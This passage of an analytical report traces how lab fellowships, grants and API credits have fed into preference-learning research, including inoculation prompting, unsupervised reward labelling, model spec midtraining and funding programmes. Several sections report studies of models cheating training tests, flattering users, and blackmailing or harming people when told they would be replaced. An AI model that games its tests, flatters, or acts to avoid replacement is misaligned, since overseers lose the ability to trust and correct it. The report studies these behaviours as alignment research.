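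This is good evidence of adoption, because Anthropic named the technique and credited earlier work for it, although it did not say which Claude models it had trained this way. Anthropic's researchers still recommend inoculation prompting. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues, lists it among the techniques labs will need because some cheating is likely to get past their checks.

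Anthropic may not have needed its fellows to find the technique. Tan's group was about to publish the same method, so Anthropic would probably have heard of it within weeks. But two Anthropic employees had advised the fellows and knew the results before publication. A month is very little time to plan and run a large reinforcement-learning study, so Anthropic's staff had probably started before the fellows' paper came out. The fellowship may have saved the company a few months at most.

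Outside groups have since examined how well the protection holds. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a prompt from Wichers and colleagues, which drew attention to a loophole, in reinforcement learning on two Qwen models. Both models cheated almost every time during training, and almost never after the researchers removed the prompt. But bad behaviour can return when a later prompt triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on answers that led them to identify as Hitler. With one inoculation prompt in training, none did so on ordinary questions, but 90% did when the same prompt appeared again. Another inoculation prompt cut other misaligned answers from 11% to 6%, but a harmless-looking request to act as an "HHH" (helpful, honest and harmless) model raised the rate significantly. Tests that use only ordinary prompts could easily miss these effects.

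### Inoculating preference data

Preference labels can be as flawed as programming tests, for example when judges favour answers that flatter them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) works out how inoculation would apply to DPO. It starts by measuring how much an instruction to misbehave raises the log-probability of an answer y to a prompt x:

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, with the instruction) − log π₀(y | x, without it)

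Here π₀ is the model before training, and β is the same as in the DPO loss. If r is the reward implied by the labels, then training with the instruction in the prompt leaves only r − β · A for the model to learn.

Suppose a model flatters the user 10% of the time and is honest otherwise, and that training on biased labels would raise the flattery to 45%. With β at 1, this increase corresponds to a reward gap of 2.0 between flattering and honest answers. If an instruction to flatter raises the rate to 40% by itself, training has to add only the last five percentage points, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20. The model's behaviour without the instruction should then change much less. As in the fellows' experiments, this depends on finding an instruction that produces the same fault as the labels.

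### A reward model without human labels

Another project with Anthropic deals much more directly with preference learning. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on comparisons that no person had labelled. They wanted a method for tasks that people find too hard to judge reliably.

Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has a pretrained model label a whole dataset and searches for labels that fit together. It scores a set of labels D as follows:

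U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum is high if the model can predict each label yᵢ from the rest. I(D) counts contradictions, such as answer A being labelled better than B and B better than A. Without this second term, the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label. The constant α, initially 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

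The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, asks the model for the likeliest label given all the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and gradually drops. With the team's settings, the search accepts a drop of 1 about 90% of the time at the first step, which lets it abandon bad early labels, but only 43% of the time by step 2,000.

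A model that has learned the concept of harmlessness can use the label on one comparison to predict the label on another. For example, if honesty is labeled more harmless than lying, the model can predict that correct code will be labeled more harmless than code that cheats its tests. Reversing both labels would be just as consistent, but a pretrained model assigns that combination a lower probability.

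Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on labels from different sources and measured accuracy, in percent:

| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| Guessing which blog author is male | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 |

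The third row covers preferences, and its last column uses one person's judgement for each training pair, while the test answers came from a majority of four people. ICM's lead of 2.5 points is modest, but matching human labels at all would save a lot of money. In the last row, the benchmark labels come from what the bloggers said about themselves. People asked to guess the same information were right only 60% of the time, so their guesses would have been very poor training labels.

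The team then tried a variant of ICM on Claude. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. They then used each reward model to train a separate assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming.

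This result is striking, but another Anthropic reward model, the one used for Claude 4 Opus, judged the answers. The assistant scored well by Anthropic's production standard, which doesn't necessarily mean that people liked its answers. The method also cannot teach a preference that the model would not think of. The researchers invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at guessing which poems this person would choose. A company would still need people to specify unusual preferences and check that the model has understood them.

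It is unclear whether the project counts as fellowship work. Ten of the 15 authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, two list universities (New York University and George Washington University), and none is identified as a fellow. A fellow could have run the Llama experiments on the usual terms. The Claude experiment needed an unreleased pretrained model, production data and an internal reward model, so it is better evidence of what researchers can do with a lab's internal access.

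Anthropic does not appear to have said that it trains released models with ICM. The clearest follow-up, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), is theoretical. It treats ICM, debate between models and other forms of self-training as ways to make a model's answers more likely when taken together. In this account, the pretrained model supplies a prior, an initial estimate of which patterns of answers are plausible, which keeps training from overfitting to a few labels. The paper helps explain why ICM might work, but it isn't evidence that any lab adopted it.

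### Model spec midtraining

Some labs write a document that describes how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution. They then train the model on examples of that behaviour, but the examples alone can leave the reasons for it unclear. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage before fine-tuning that trains the model on many generated documents discussing the spec and the reasons behind it.

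In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas like art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

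A more serious test put the model in charge of a fictional company's email, where it discovered that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by doing harm. The average rate of misaligned behaviour, in percent, was as follows:

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

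On Qwen3-32B, the version without midtraining caught up with the midtrained one when given enough fine-tuning data. Midtraining may therefore matter less to a lab that can do a lot of fine-tuning.

Chloe Li and Nevan Wichers were Anthropic fellows, and their three advisers, Sara Price, Samuel Marks and Jon Kutasov, worked at the company. Three days after their post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic had improved the training of Claude itself. In one method, which looks very similar to the fellows' method, Anthropic trained the model on generated documents about Claude's constitution before the later stages of training. A large set of these documents, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. Anthropic says it has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model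 since Claude Opus 4.5.

All three of the fellows' advisers also co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*, but neither that post nor Anthropic's shorter version for general readers, *Teaching Claude why*, mentions model spec midtraining or Li and Wichers. The timing also makes it hard to credit the fellows. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, about six months before the fellows' post, and Kutasov and colleagues trace the document training to Anthropic's earlier work on auditing models. The idea may well have passed from Anthropic to its fellows. The fellows could still have influenced later versions through their advisers, but nothing published shows that they did.

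*Teaching Claude Why* also reveals a weakness in Anthropic's preference learning. The company had tried to reduce misbehaviour by training on transcripts in which the model resisted temptation. When a language model selected the transcripts, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Using Anthropic's RLHF preference model to select them worked even less well, probably because that model judged such situations poorly. Training on responses that also explained the model's values reduced the rate to about 3%.

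### What mentors' choices do

A project that a mentor proposes starts with a better chance of adoption, because the mentor knows the lab's problems and at least one employee already understands the result when the fellow leaves. Samuel Marks, for example, co-wrote the fellows' papers on inoculation and midtraining, the ICM paper and *Teaching Claude Why*. An academic who posts a paper online depends on someone at the lab reading it.

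The lab can also use what fellows have learned by hiring them. Anthropic names Minh Le among the fellows who worked on subliminal learning, the finding that one model can pass traits to another through seemingly unrelated data. Le also co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's best-documented use of a fellow's work outside model training is a method that needs only a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). The company calls it a key component of the safeguards for its more dangerous models.

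But these advantages make the fellowship's effect harder to measure. Mentors propose problems the lab already cares about and may already be working on. If Anthropic later uses a similar method, as it did with documents about the constitution, the fellow's paper may be a public by-product of internal work. The evidence of a contribution is stronger for inoculation prompting, because Anthropic named the method and credited earlier research.

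The terms also favour projects that change the text a model learns from, as inoculation and midtraining both do. A fellow with four months and open models can change some prompts or generate a new dataset. A new reinforcement-learning algorithm would be harder to develop, since faults such as GRPO's instability in very large models may not show up in the models a fellow can train.

Public APIs suit comparisons between companies better. In a project led by a fellow, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 questions that set one principle against another and gave them to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Their paper, *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, reports thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the specs. This matters for preference learning because human and AI judges can't apply a guideline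 consistently if it contradicts itself.

Fellows can reshape a project, but they start from a list written by the lab's employees. A question stays off that list if no mentor has time for it, wants it answered or thinks four months is enough to answer it. For instance, Anthropic's listed research areas do not include how different groups of people disagree about good answers, which is an obvious subject for social scientists. An academic who wants to study these disagreements needs support that does not depend on a mentor choosing the question.

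## What have research grants and API or compute credits produced?

Grants let academics choose their own research questions. AI companies, governments and philanthropists have put tens of millions of dollars into grants for AI safety since 2023, and some of that money has gone to people who study preference learning. But no lab seems to have reported training a released model with an algorithm that came from one of these grants or from a study done with free credits. The clearest effect on a deployed model is one principle in Claude 3's constitution, which came from a joint project on public input.

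### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, launched a $10 million grants programme. The programme belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team worried that RLHF might not be enough for such systems, because people can't reliably tell whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run. OpenAI therefore asked in *Superalignment Fast Grants* for research on weak-to-strong generalisation (what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor), on using AI to help people judge other AI, and on how models work internally.

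Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply to OpenAI's fund for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, split equally between a stipend and computing and research costs. The $75,000 for computing and research would pay for four H100 chips running for a year at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by the Allen Institute's figures for Olmo 3. Only 50 of 2,700 applicants won funding, according to a *Research Highlight* profile from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. If OpenAI spent the whole fund, the average grant was about $200,000.

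OpenAI told applicants that in return it expected only a brief email every quarter and public results at the end. It hoped to pay the fellows' computing money directly to them, so that students rather than their universities would decide how to use it. Winners could join a Slack workspace with OpenAI's researchers, and the company planned to hold office hours.

### Papers by grant holders

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) is the clearest example of a preference-learning paper that credits the Fast Grants. A team led from Carnegie Mellon University trained reward models only on the easier problems in MATH, then used them to score a model's solutions to harder ones. The idea is that the ability to judge solutions may carry over to hard problems better than the ability to produce them. With this supervision, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored 34.0% on a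 500-problem test, and a 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% when the reward model helped choose among 1,024 solutions per problem.

It is unclear how much of this OpenAI paid for. The paper first appeared in March 2024, a month before some winners received their grants, so much of the work was probably done before the grant arrived. The acknowledgements also list a Microsoft research programme, a Google fellowship and the National Science Foundation. Zhiqing Sun, the lead author, later joined OpenAI, but that is only weak evidence that the company adopted the method.

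Silviu Pitis, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, won $150,000 for a project much closer to everyday preference learning. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What do we want AI to optimize for?*, a profile from an institute at his university, describes the question as how unstated assumptions by human supervisors affect an AI system's decisions. A label that says answer A beats answer B leaves out what the judge was looking for. If z stands for that missing context, the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers A is

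P(A beats B | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(A beats B | x, z)

Suppose a student asks for help with an essay about pineapple on pizza. Answer A covers nutrition and history, and answer B covers economics. If 60% of the people who send this prompt want an essay like A, 40% want one like B, and each group prefers the answer that suits it 95% of the time, A wins 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59% of comparisons. An ordinary reward model would learn that A is slightly better, although almost everyone strongly prefers one of the two.

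*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), which Pitis co-wrote, tackles this with a dataset of preference reversals. GPT-4 wrote pairs of good answers together with two reasonable criteria, one favouring each answer. It also turned each criterion into a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition. Without the context, a model can only guess, so it scores about 50%. With the context, the accuracies in percent were as follows:

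| Judge | Given a criterion | Given a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| The same model after training on reversals | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 |

The second row overstates the trained model's performance because the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs. On real human choices from the website Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4 guessing the context, the trained model scored 78.1%, slightly below the original's 79.3%. Training did make the model more responsive to instructions. When the researchers told the models to rate bad answers higher, the original still gave the human's preferred answer the higher rating 65% of the time, compared with 52% for the trained model.

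Another experiment might interest a lab that wants to personalise its models more. The researchers gave GPT-4 between 2 and 32 of an invented user's choices and asked it to write a profile of that user. With no profile, the trained reward model correctly predicted the user's other choices 53% of the time. This rose to 76% with a profile based on 32 choices, and to 80% with the user's true profile. Both the users and the data were synthetic, so real people might be harder to summarise.

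But the Fast Grant probably didn't produce this paper either. The paper came out in July 2024, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute profile, written later that year, still describes the funded project as future work.

Zhiyuan Li of TTIC and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton jointly won a grant in April 2024 to study the theory of weak-to-strong generalisation. Six months later, Arora's group published *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), one of the more important studies of how DPO fails, but its acknowledgements list different funders. The paper starts from the fact that the preferred answer can become less likely during DPO training, the problem that led Meta to add a second term to its DPO loss. The lost probability can shift to an answer with the opposite meaning. When the researchers trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

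The researchers then used DPO to try to make two fairly safe models refuse more unsafe requests, but the models refused fewer. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. Training made the rejected refusal less likely, and because the preferred refusal was very similar, it became less likely too. This left more probability for harmful answers.

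To find the pairs that cause this, the group worked out a score from the model's own internal vectors:

score = h̄_w · h̄_l − ‖h̄_w‖²

Here h̄_w is the average vector the model computes while reading the preferred answer, and h̄_l is the same for the rejected one. The score is high when the model represents the two answers similarly. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals. An added loss term like Meta's also prevented it, but filtering raised refusals more. Any lab that uses DPO for safety training could try this filter with little compute, since it takes one pass over the data, but no lab seems to have said that it uses the filter.

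The paper's acknowledgements list the National Science Foundation, the US Navy's and Pentagon's research agencies, and the Simons Foundation, among others. OpenAI's grant may have paid for different work in the same group, or freed other money for this paper, but the acknowledgements aren't enough to tell.

Some awards are hard to assign to a programme. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* reports a $133,000 grant to Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, to study when weak human supervision can improve a strong model. Ho compares the problem to chess, where a weak player may learn more from a slightly better player than from a world champion, whose positions the weak player will seldom encounter. The topic closely fits the Fast Grants, but the announcement doesn't mention them.

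### After the team closed

The Next Web reports that OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, but Fortune (2024) reported that the company never delivered it. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, a month after Li and Arora won their grant. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work.

The closure doesn't appear to have cancelled the grants, since Pitis's project was still going ahead that autumn. But the recipients lost the people at OpenAI who had chosen their topics and had the most reason to test their results. OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship if the first year went well, but doesn't seem to have done so under that name. Its 2026 Safety Fellowship is a separate programme.

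### The Alignment Project

Early in 2026, OpenAI made its next large grant, giving $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had started in July 2025. The UK government chooses which projects to fund. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, government agencies and philanthropists from several countries also support the fund.

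UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total funding at £27 million, so OpenAI's share is about a fifth. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It invited 101 teams to submit full proposals, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. Projects typically get £50,000 to £1 million, and some also get computing power and expert support.

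Only a little of this appears to concern preferences. In one project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates. They are also studying what such a system should remember or deliberately forget. They use tools from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that lead self-interested people to a good result. A lab could use such a theory to decide how much a chatbot should adjust to each user, but it would still need an algorithm to make the adjustments.

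OpenAI argues that outsiders should explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, because today's dominant methods may stop working as models improve. That is a good reason to fund research, but it makes quick adoption less likely, because such ideas will often be hard to add to a lab's current training.

UK AISI said applications for a second round would open in summer 2026. No list of second-round winners seems to have appeared by early December.

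### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund has even less to do with preference learning. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with help from philanthropists. Its funding totals just over $10 million. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Most deal with biosecurity, cybersecurity or the testing of AI agents, and none has preference learning in its title.

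The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, first ran the fund. The Frontier Model Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security, which leaves little room for academics who want to study how models are trained on people's judgements.

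### Public input on model behaviour

Preference learning also raises the question of whose preferences a model should learn. Annotators usually follow a company's guidelines, so the company has made many of the choices before anyone compares two answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to let the public help write such rules.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to build and test ways for groups of people to decide how a chatbot should behave. One team, the Meaning Alignment Institute, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what should matter when a model answers divisive questions, such as one from a girl considering an abortion. Participants then compared the reasons behind answers, rather than the answers themselves, by judging which of two values was wiser in a given situation. These judgements linked the values into a network.

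Ariel Procaccia of Harvard and other academics worked on a method called generative social choice. A language model writes statements that might win support, and an algorithm picks a few so that every large enough group of like-minded people gets one it agrees with. Ordinary reward models average over such groups, but a small set of statements could keep the minority's view visible. Somebody would still have to decide how a single chatbot should act when the statements conflict.

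In January 2024, OpenAI said it would form a team called Collective Alignment to build on the grants. The company published its first Model Spec that May. In August 2025, it reported a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that followed the Spec and found that people mostly agreed with the Spec. It turned the disagreements into proposed changes, accepted some, and put off or rejected others.

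The grants plausibly influenced these changes, but only indirectly. They helped create the team that ran the survey, but the survey looks more like ordinary preference collection than the deliberation most of the ten teams had tried. OpenAI didn't credit any of the teams' methods with a particular change to the Spec. A change to the Spec also doesn't prove that a model changed, because OpenAI has cautioned that its deployed models don't fully follow the document.

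In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support and rewrote them as principles to form a public constitution. About half of its ideas matched those in Anthropic's own constitution.

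A constitution of this kind directly affects preference learning. In Anthropic's method, a model selects which of two answers better fits a principle, producing a comparison without a human annotator. These comparisons train the preference model used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on its standard one. The two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, with some of the clearest reductions for disability and physical appearance.

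Anthropic used this model only for research. But when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from Collective Constitutional AI, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. This is strong evidence of adoption, but the addition was only one principle among dozens, and Anthropic didn't measure its effect separately. In January 2026 the company replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains Claude's values in prose, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the public's contribution remains.

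### Credits for using a lab's models

Credits are much smaller than grants and far easier to give away. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits to use its public models. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need a current affiliation with a university, research organisation or nonprofit that does research. The company reviews applications four times a year and takes another four to six weeks to issue the credits, so someone who just misses a review may wait more than four months. The credits expire after a year, with no extensions, and a researcher who moves to another university has to apply again.

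OpenAI's programme favours early-career researchers and people at institutions with little money. It lists alignment with human preferences among its areas of interest, and recipients must follow OpenAI's usage rules and publication policy. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program also offers free API credits for work on AI safety and alignment.

The studies that acknowledge such credits mostly measure preferences or find faults in how labs use preferences. *SEAL* (2024) used OpenAI's programme to study what reward models reward. It had a language model label answers for wanted features, such as being helpful, and unwanted ones, then calculated how strongly each feature predicted the reward model's score. The programme also permitted queries that OpenAI's ordinary restrictions might have blocked, which matters in a study of harmful dialogue. But the reward models came from an open-source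 project, and the dialogues came from Anthropic, which had released them in 2022.

OpenAI provided GPT-4o credits for *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). The paper examines how much freedom annotators have when the principles they should follow conflict or don't settle which answer is better. For example, people told to prefer honest and kind answers must decide for themselves when one answer is honest but unkind and the other is kind but dishonest. The researchers developed ways to measure how arbitrarily people and models use this freedom. One of the researchers, Lucas Monteiro Paes, also had an Apple fellowship, and European, Flemish and US public money supported the wider project.

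*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a project Hannah Rose Kirk led as a doctoral student at Oxford, links the backgrounds and stated preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of answers in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Hugging Face provided research access or credits. Meta gave a grant, Microsoft contributed cloud computing, and a philanthropic foundation and the US government helped pay for annotation.

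Credits made it possible to collect the PRISM data, which labs might not have gathered themselves. No single company would have had much reason to, since the data covers competitors' models and measures who disagrees with whom. Other academics have used PRISM widely, but no lab seems to have said that it trained a released model on the data.

A newer programme at OpenAI is much bigger but suits this kind of study less well. In mid-2026 the company began offering academics free access to ChatGPT, starting with 10,000 people and aiming for 100,000 through 2027. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the programme is part of a commitment of more than $250 million for outside research. Participants get ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, which can help them write training code or analyse results, but they don't get API credits for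 labelling a large dataset automatically. The newer programme is also limited at first to selected universities that do a lot of research, while the older one favours people with few resources.

### What $1,000 buys

Suppose a researcher wants a model to compare two answers of 400 tokens each. The prompt and the judging instructions add another 400 tokens, so the judge reads 1,200, and it writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written when OpenAI released it in August 2025. One verdict at those prices costs

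1,200 × $1.25/1,000,000 + 300 × $10/1,000,000 = $0.0015 + $0.0030 = $0.0045

Judge models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so a careful researcher would query the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, at a total cost of $0.009 a pair. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 mini cost a fifth as much. Newer models have their own prices, and the same budget will label half as many pairs if the judge costs twice as much.

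Lambert puts a human comparison at $1 to more than $10. For training, the table again assumes $2 per GPU-hour:

| Purchase | Cost of one | Number for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison by GPT-5, in both orders | $0.009 | About 111,000 |
| Comparison by GPT-5 mini, in both orders | $0.0018 | About 556,000 |
| Human comparison | $1 to $10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Day of training on four H100s | $192 | About five |
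| 18-hour preference job on 64 H100s, as for Olmo 3 | $2,304 | Less than half |

One small award therefore pays for about two-thirds as many comparisons as are in the Anthropic dialogues that Rafailov and colleagues used to test DPO. This assumes that the researcher's own model writes the answers, as on-policy data require. If GPT-5 writes the answers as well as judging them, the cost roughly doubles, and the data have the mismatch described earlier.

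The $1,000 in credits is worth much less to a researcher who doubts the AI judge and wants human comparisons. Even if OpenAI gave cash instead, $1,000 would buy only 200 comparisons at $5 each. That is enough to estimate how often the judge agrees with people to within about seven percentage points, but far from enough to train a good reward model. The credits also can't pay for the GPU time in the table, so a researcher who used them to label 100,000 pairs would still need a machine to train on those labels.

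Credits for training services fill part of this gap. Thinking Machines Lab, the company that hired Rafael Rafailov, sells access to Tinker, which runs users' training code on the company's machines. In late 2025 it announced research grants starting at $5,000 in credits, and credits of $250 per student for university courses. Users write their own training loop and can supply their own loss function, so they can test a new preference algorithm. Tinker trains small sets of weights added to open-weight models and leaves the original weights fixed. This costs less than training the whole model, but the results may not show how a method behaves when a lab trains every weight.

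Microsoft's programme for outside research on large models provides Azure cloud credits, and both *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* acknowledge it. Researchers face the fewest limits on what they can try when they use rented machines, provided the model's weights are public.

### What an API cannot provide

A chat API takes in text and returns text, which is enough to use a model as a judge but not to run most preference-learning algorithms. DPO, for instance, compares how likely the policy and the reference model are to produce each of two given answers. A researcher who sees only a finished answer can't calculate those probabilities or update the model's weights. Some APIs report probabilities for a few likely tokens as the model writes, but these don't give the probability of an arbitrary answer from a dataset.

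Fine-tuning services remove some of these limits. OpenAI's DPO service changes the weights of a private copy of a model, but the company keeps the weights and chooses which algorithms to offer, so a student who invents a replacement for DPO can't try it there. The filter from *Unintentional Unalignment* requires the model's internal vectors, so developing it required downloadable models.

API credits also don't give researchers access to a lab's reward model, which the lab uses during training and doesn't need to include in the product. *SEAL* had to study open reward models for this reason. Companies seldom sell access to earlier checkpoints either, so an academic can measure how often GPT-4o flatters its users but can't tell which part of its training caused the flattery.

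A lab can also withdraw a model, and then no one can exactly repeat a study that used it as a judge, even if the researchers published every prompt.

### Why adoption is hard to find

The simplest explanation for why labs have not yet adopted methods from the Alignment Project is that it is too new. Its first projects started in 2026, and many of them are theoretical. Meta reported using DPO 14 months after the Stanford paper appeared, which was very fast. Apple took five years to adopt the leave-one-out estimator developed in Amsterdam.

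Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the Fast Grants, whose winners have had more than two and a half years. But the grants' results are hard to trace. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a list of the 50 recipients, so outsiders have to find them through university news pages and paper acknowledgements. Labs that adopt a method cite the paper, not the grant, and papers with several funders rarely specify what each one paid for. A useful result could therefore have reached a lab without anyone connecting it to OpenAI's money.

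Better records would probably not reveal another preference algorithm as widely used as DPO, though. Such an algorithm would be easy to notice, and its inventors would have good reason to acknowledge their funder. The programme mostly paid for research on supervising future models, and OpenAI closed the team that might have tried the results on OpenAI's own models. Both facts make adoption less likely, whatever the quality of the research.

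With credits, the problem is tracing their effects. A thousand dollars in credits pays for measurements, and a lab that learns from a measurement may simply rewrite its instructions to annotators. A company could revise its guidelines because of *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, for example, without leaving any public trace. Outsiders can't count such cases, and the companies that give out credits don't appear to publish what the credits produced.

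The Alignment Project should be easier to judge because UK AISI has published the full list of its first 60 projects. In a few years, outsiders will be able to check what each team published and whether any lab cites it.

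## Who decides what may be published, and when?

A lab has a great deal of say over a paper that an intern writes on its machines, and almost none over one that academics write from downloaded data. Between these extremes, its control depends mostly on how much confidential information it has shared. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, for example, gave researchers money and asked for public results at the end. A newer OpenAI programme gives economists company data as well as money, and they have to put their papers through a company review.

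### What the agreements contain

People who download a lab's dataset or checkpoint accept a licence. It may limit what they build or sell, but it doesn't normally entitle the lab to see their papers before publication.

API users have nearly as much freedom. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its API, including work on weaknesses, safety problems and bias, and doesn't ask to approve papers first. But if a publication concerns security or misuse, OpenAI says it "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users", without specifying them. It also asks researchers to report safety or security problems immediately through its disclosure programme. The policy binds API customers because OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) made it part of their contract. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, lists it as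 part of OpenAI's general Terms of Use in May 2026.

For safety researchers who use free OpenAI credits, losing access is probably a bigger risk than being stopped from publishing. An automated filter could easily flag a study of harmful requests as misuse. OpenAI tells these researchers to appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake.

In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to test unreleased models, including o3-mini. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) contain no clause on reviewing papers, but they allow OpenAI to read the researchers' prompts and the model's answers to enforce the terms. OpenAI may also end access without notice, which could leave a half-finished study with too little data to publish.

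OpenAI (2026) set stricter conditions in its June call for proposals for the Economic Research Exchange, a programme on how AI affects workers, firms and households. The economists receive approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. They design and analyse their studies independently, but must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's own economists and coordinate publication "through the agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says this ensures accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The requirement for context is worrying because the company and an economist could argue about it for months, and the call sets no deadline for the review. OpenAI describes the terms as preliminary, so the signed contracts may differ. The programme does not concern preference learning, but an academic who wanted data on which answers ChatGPT users prefer would probably face similar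 conditions.

Fellowship research is intended for publication from the start, but Anthropic doesn't say in its fellowship advertisement who reviews a fellow's paper or owns the code. Fellows seldom work with internal systems, so they have less confidential information to disclose than interns do. Their mentors can raise objections long before the fellows write a draft.

Interns normally need their employer's approval to publish. DeepSeek let its interns publish GRPO, and Meta let New York University students publish their work on DPO, but labs don't publish lists of the papers they refuse, so outsiders can't calculate how often they refuse.

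| Arrangement | Who approves a paper | Time limit on review | What the lab may withhold | Who owns code and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released data and checkpoints | Nobody at the lab | No review | Whatever it has not released | Researchers own their code; a licence covers the lab's data and weights |
| OpenAI API, paid or on credits | Nobody, with an exception for security and misuse | No review | Weights and internal data | Customers own the outputs, with limits on their use |
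| OpenAI early access (2024) | No approval clause | None stated | Further access | Not stated |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | No review requested | No review | Internal models and data | Usually the researcher or university |
| OpenAI Economic Research Exchange | Publication goes through an OpenAI review | None stated | Conversations, and other data under the agreement | Not stated |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Not stated | Not stated | Internal models and data | Not stated |
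| Internships | Usually the lab | Set by the lab | Anything confidential | The lab |

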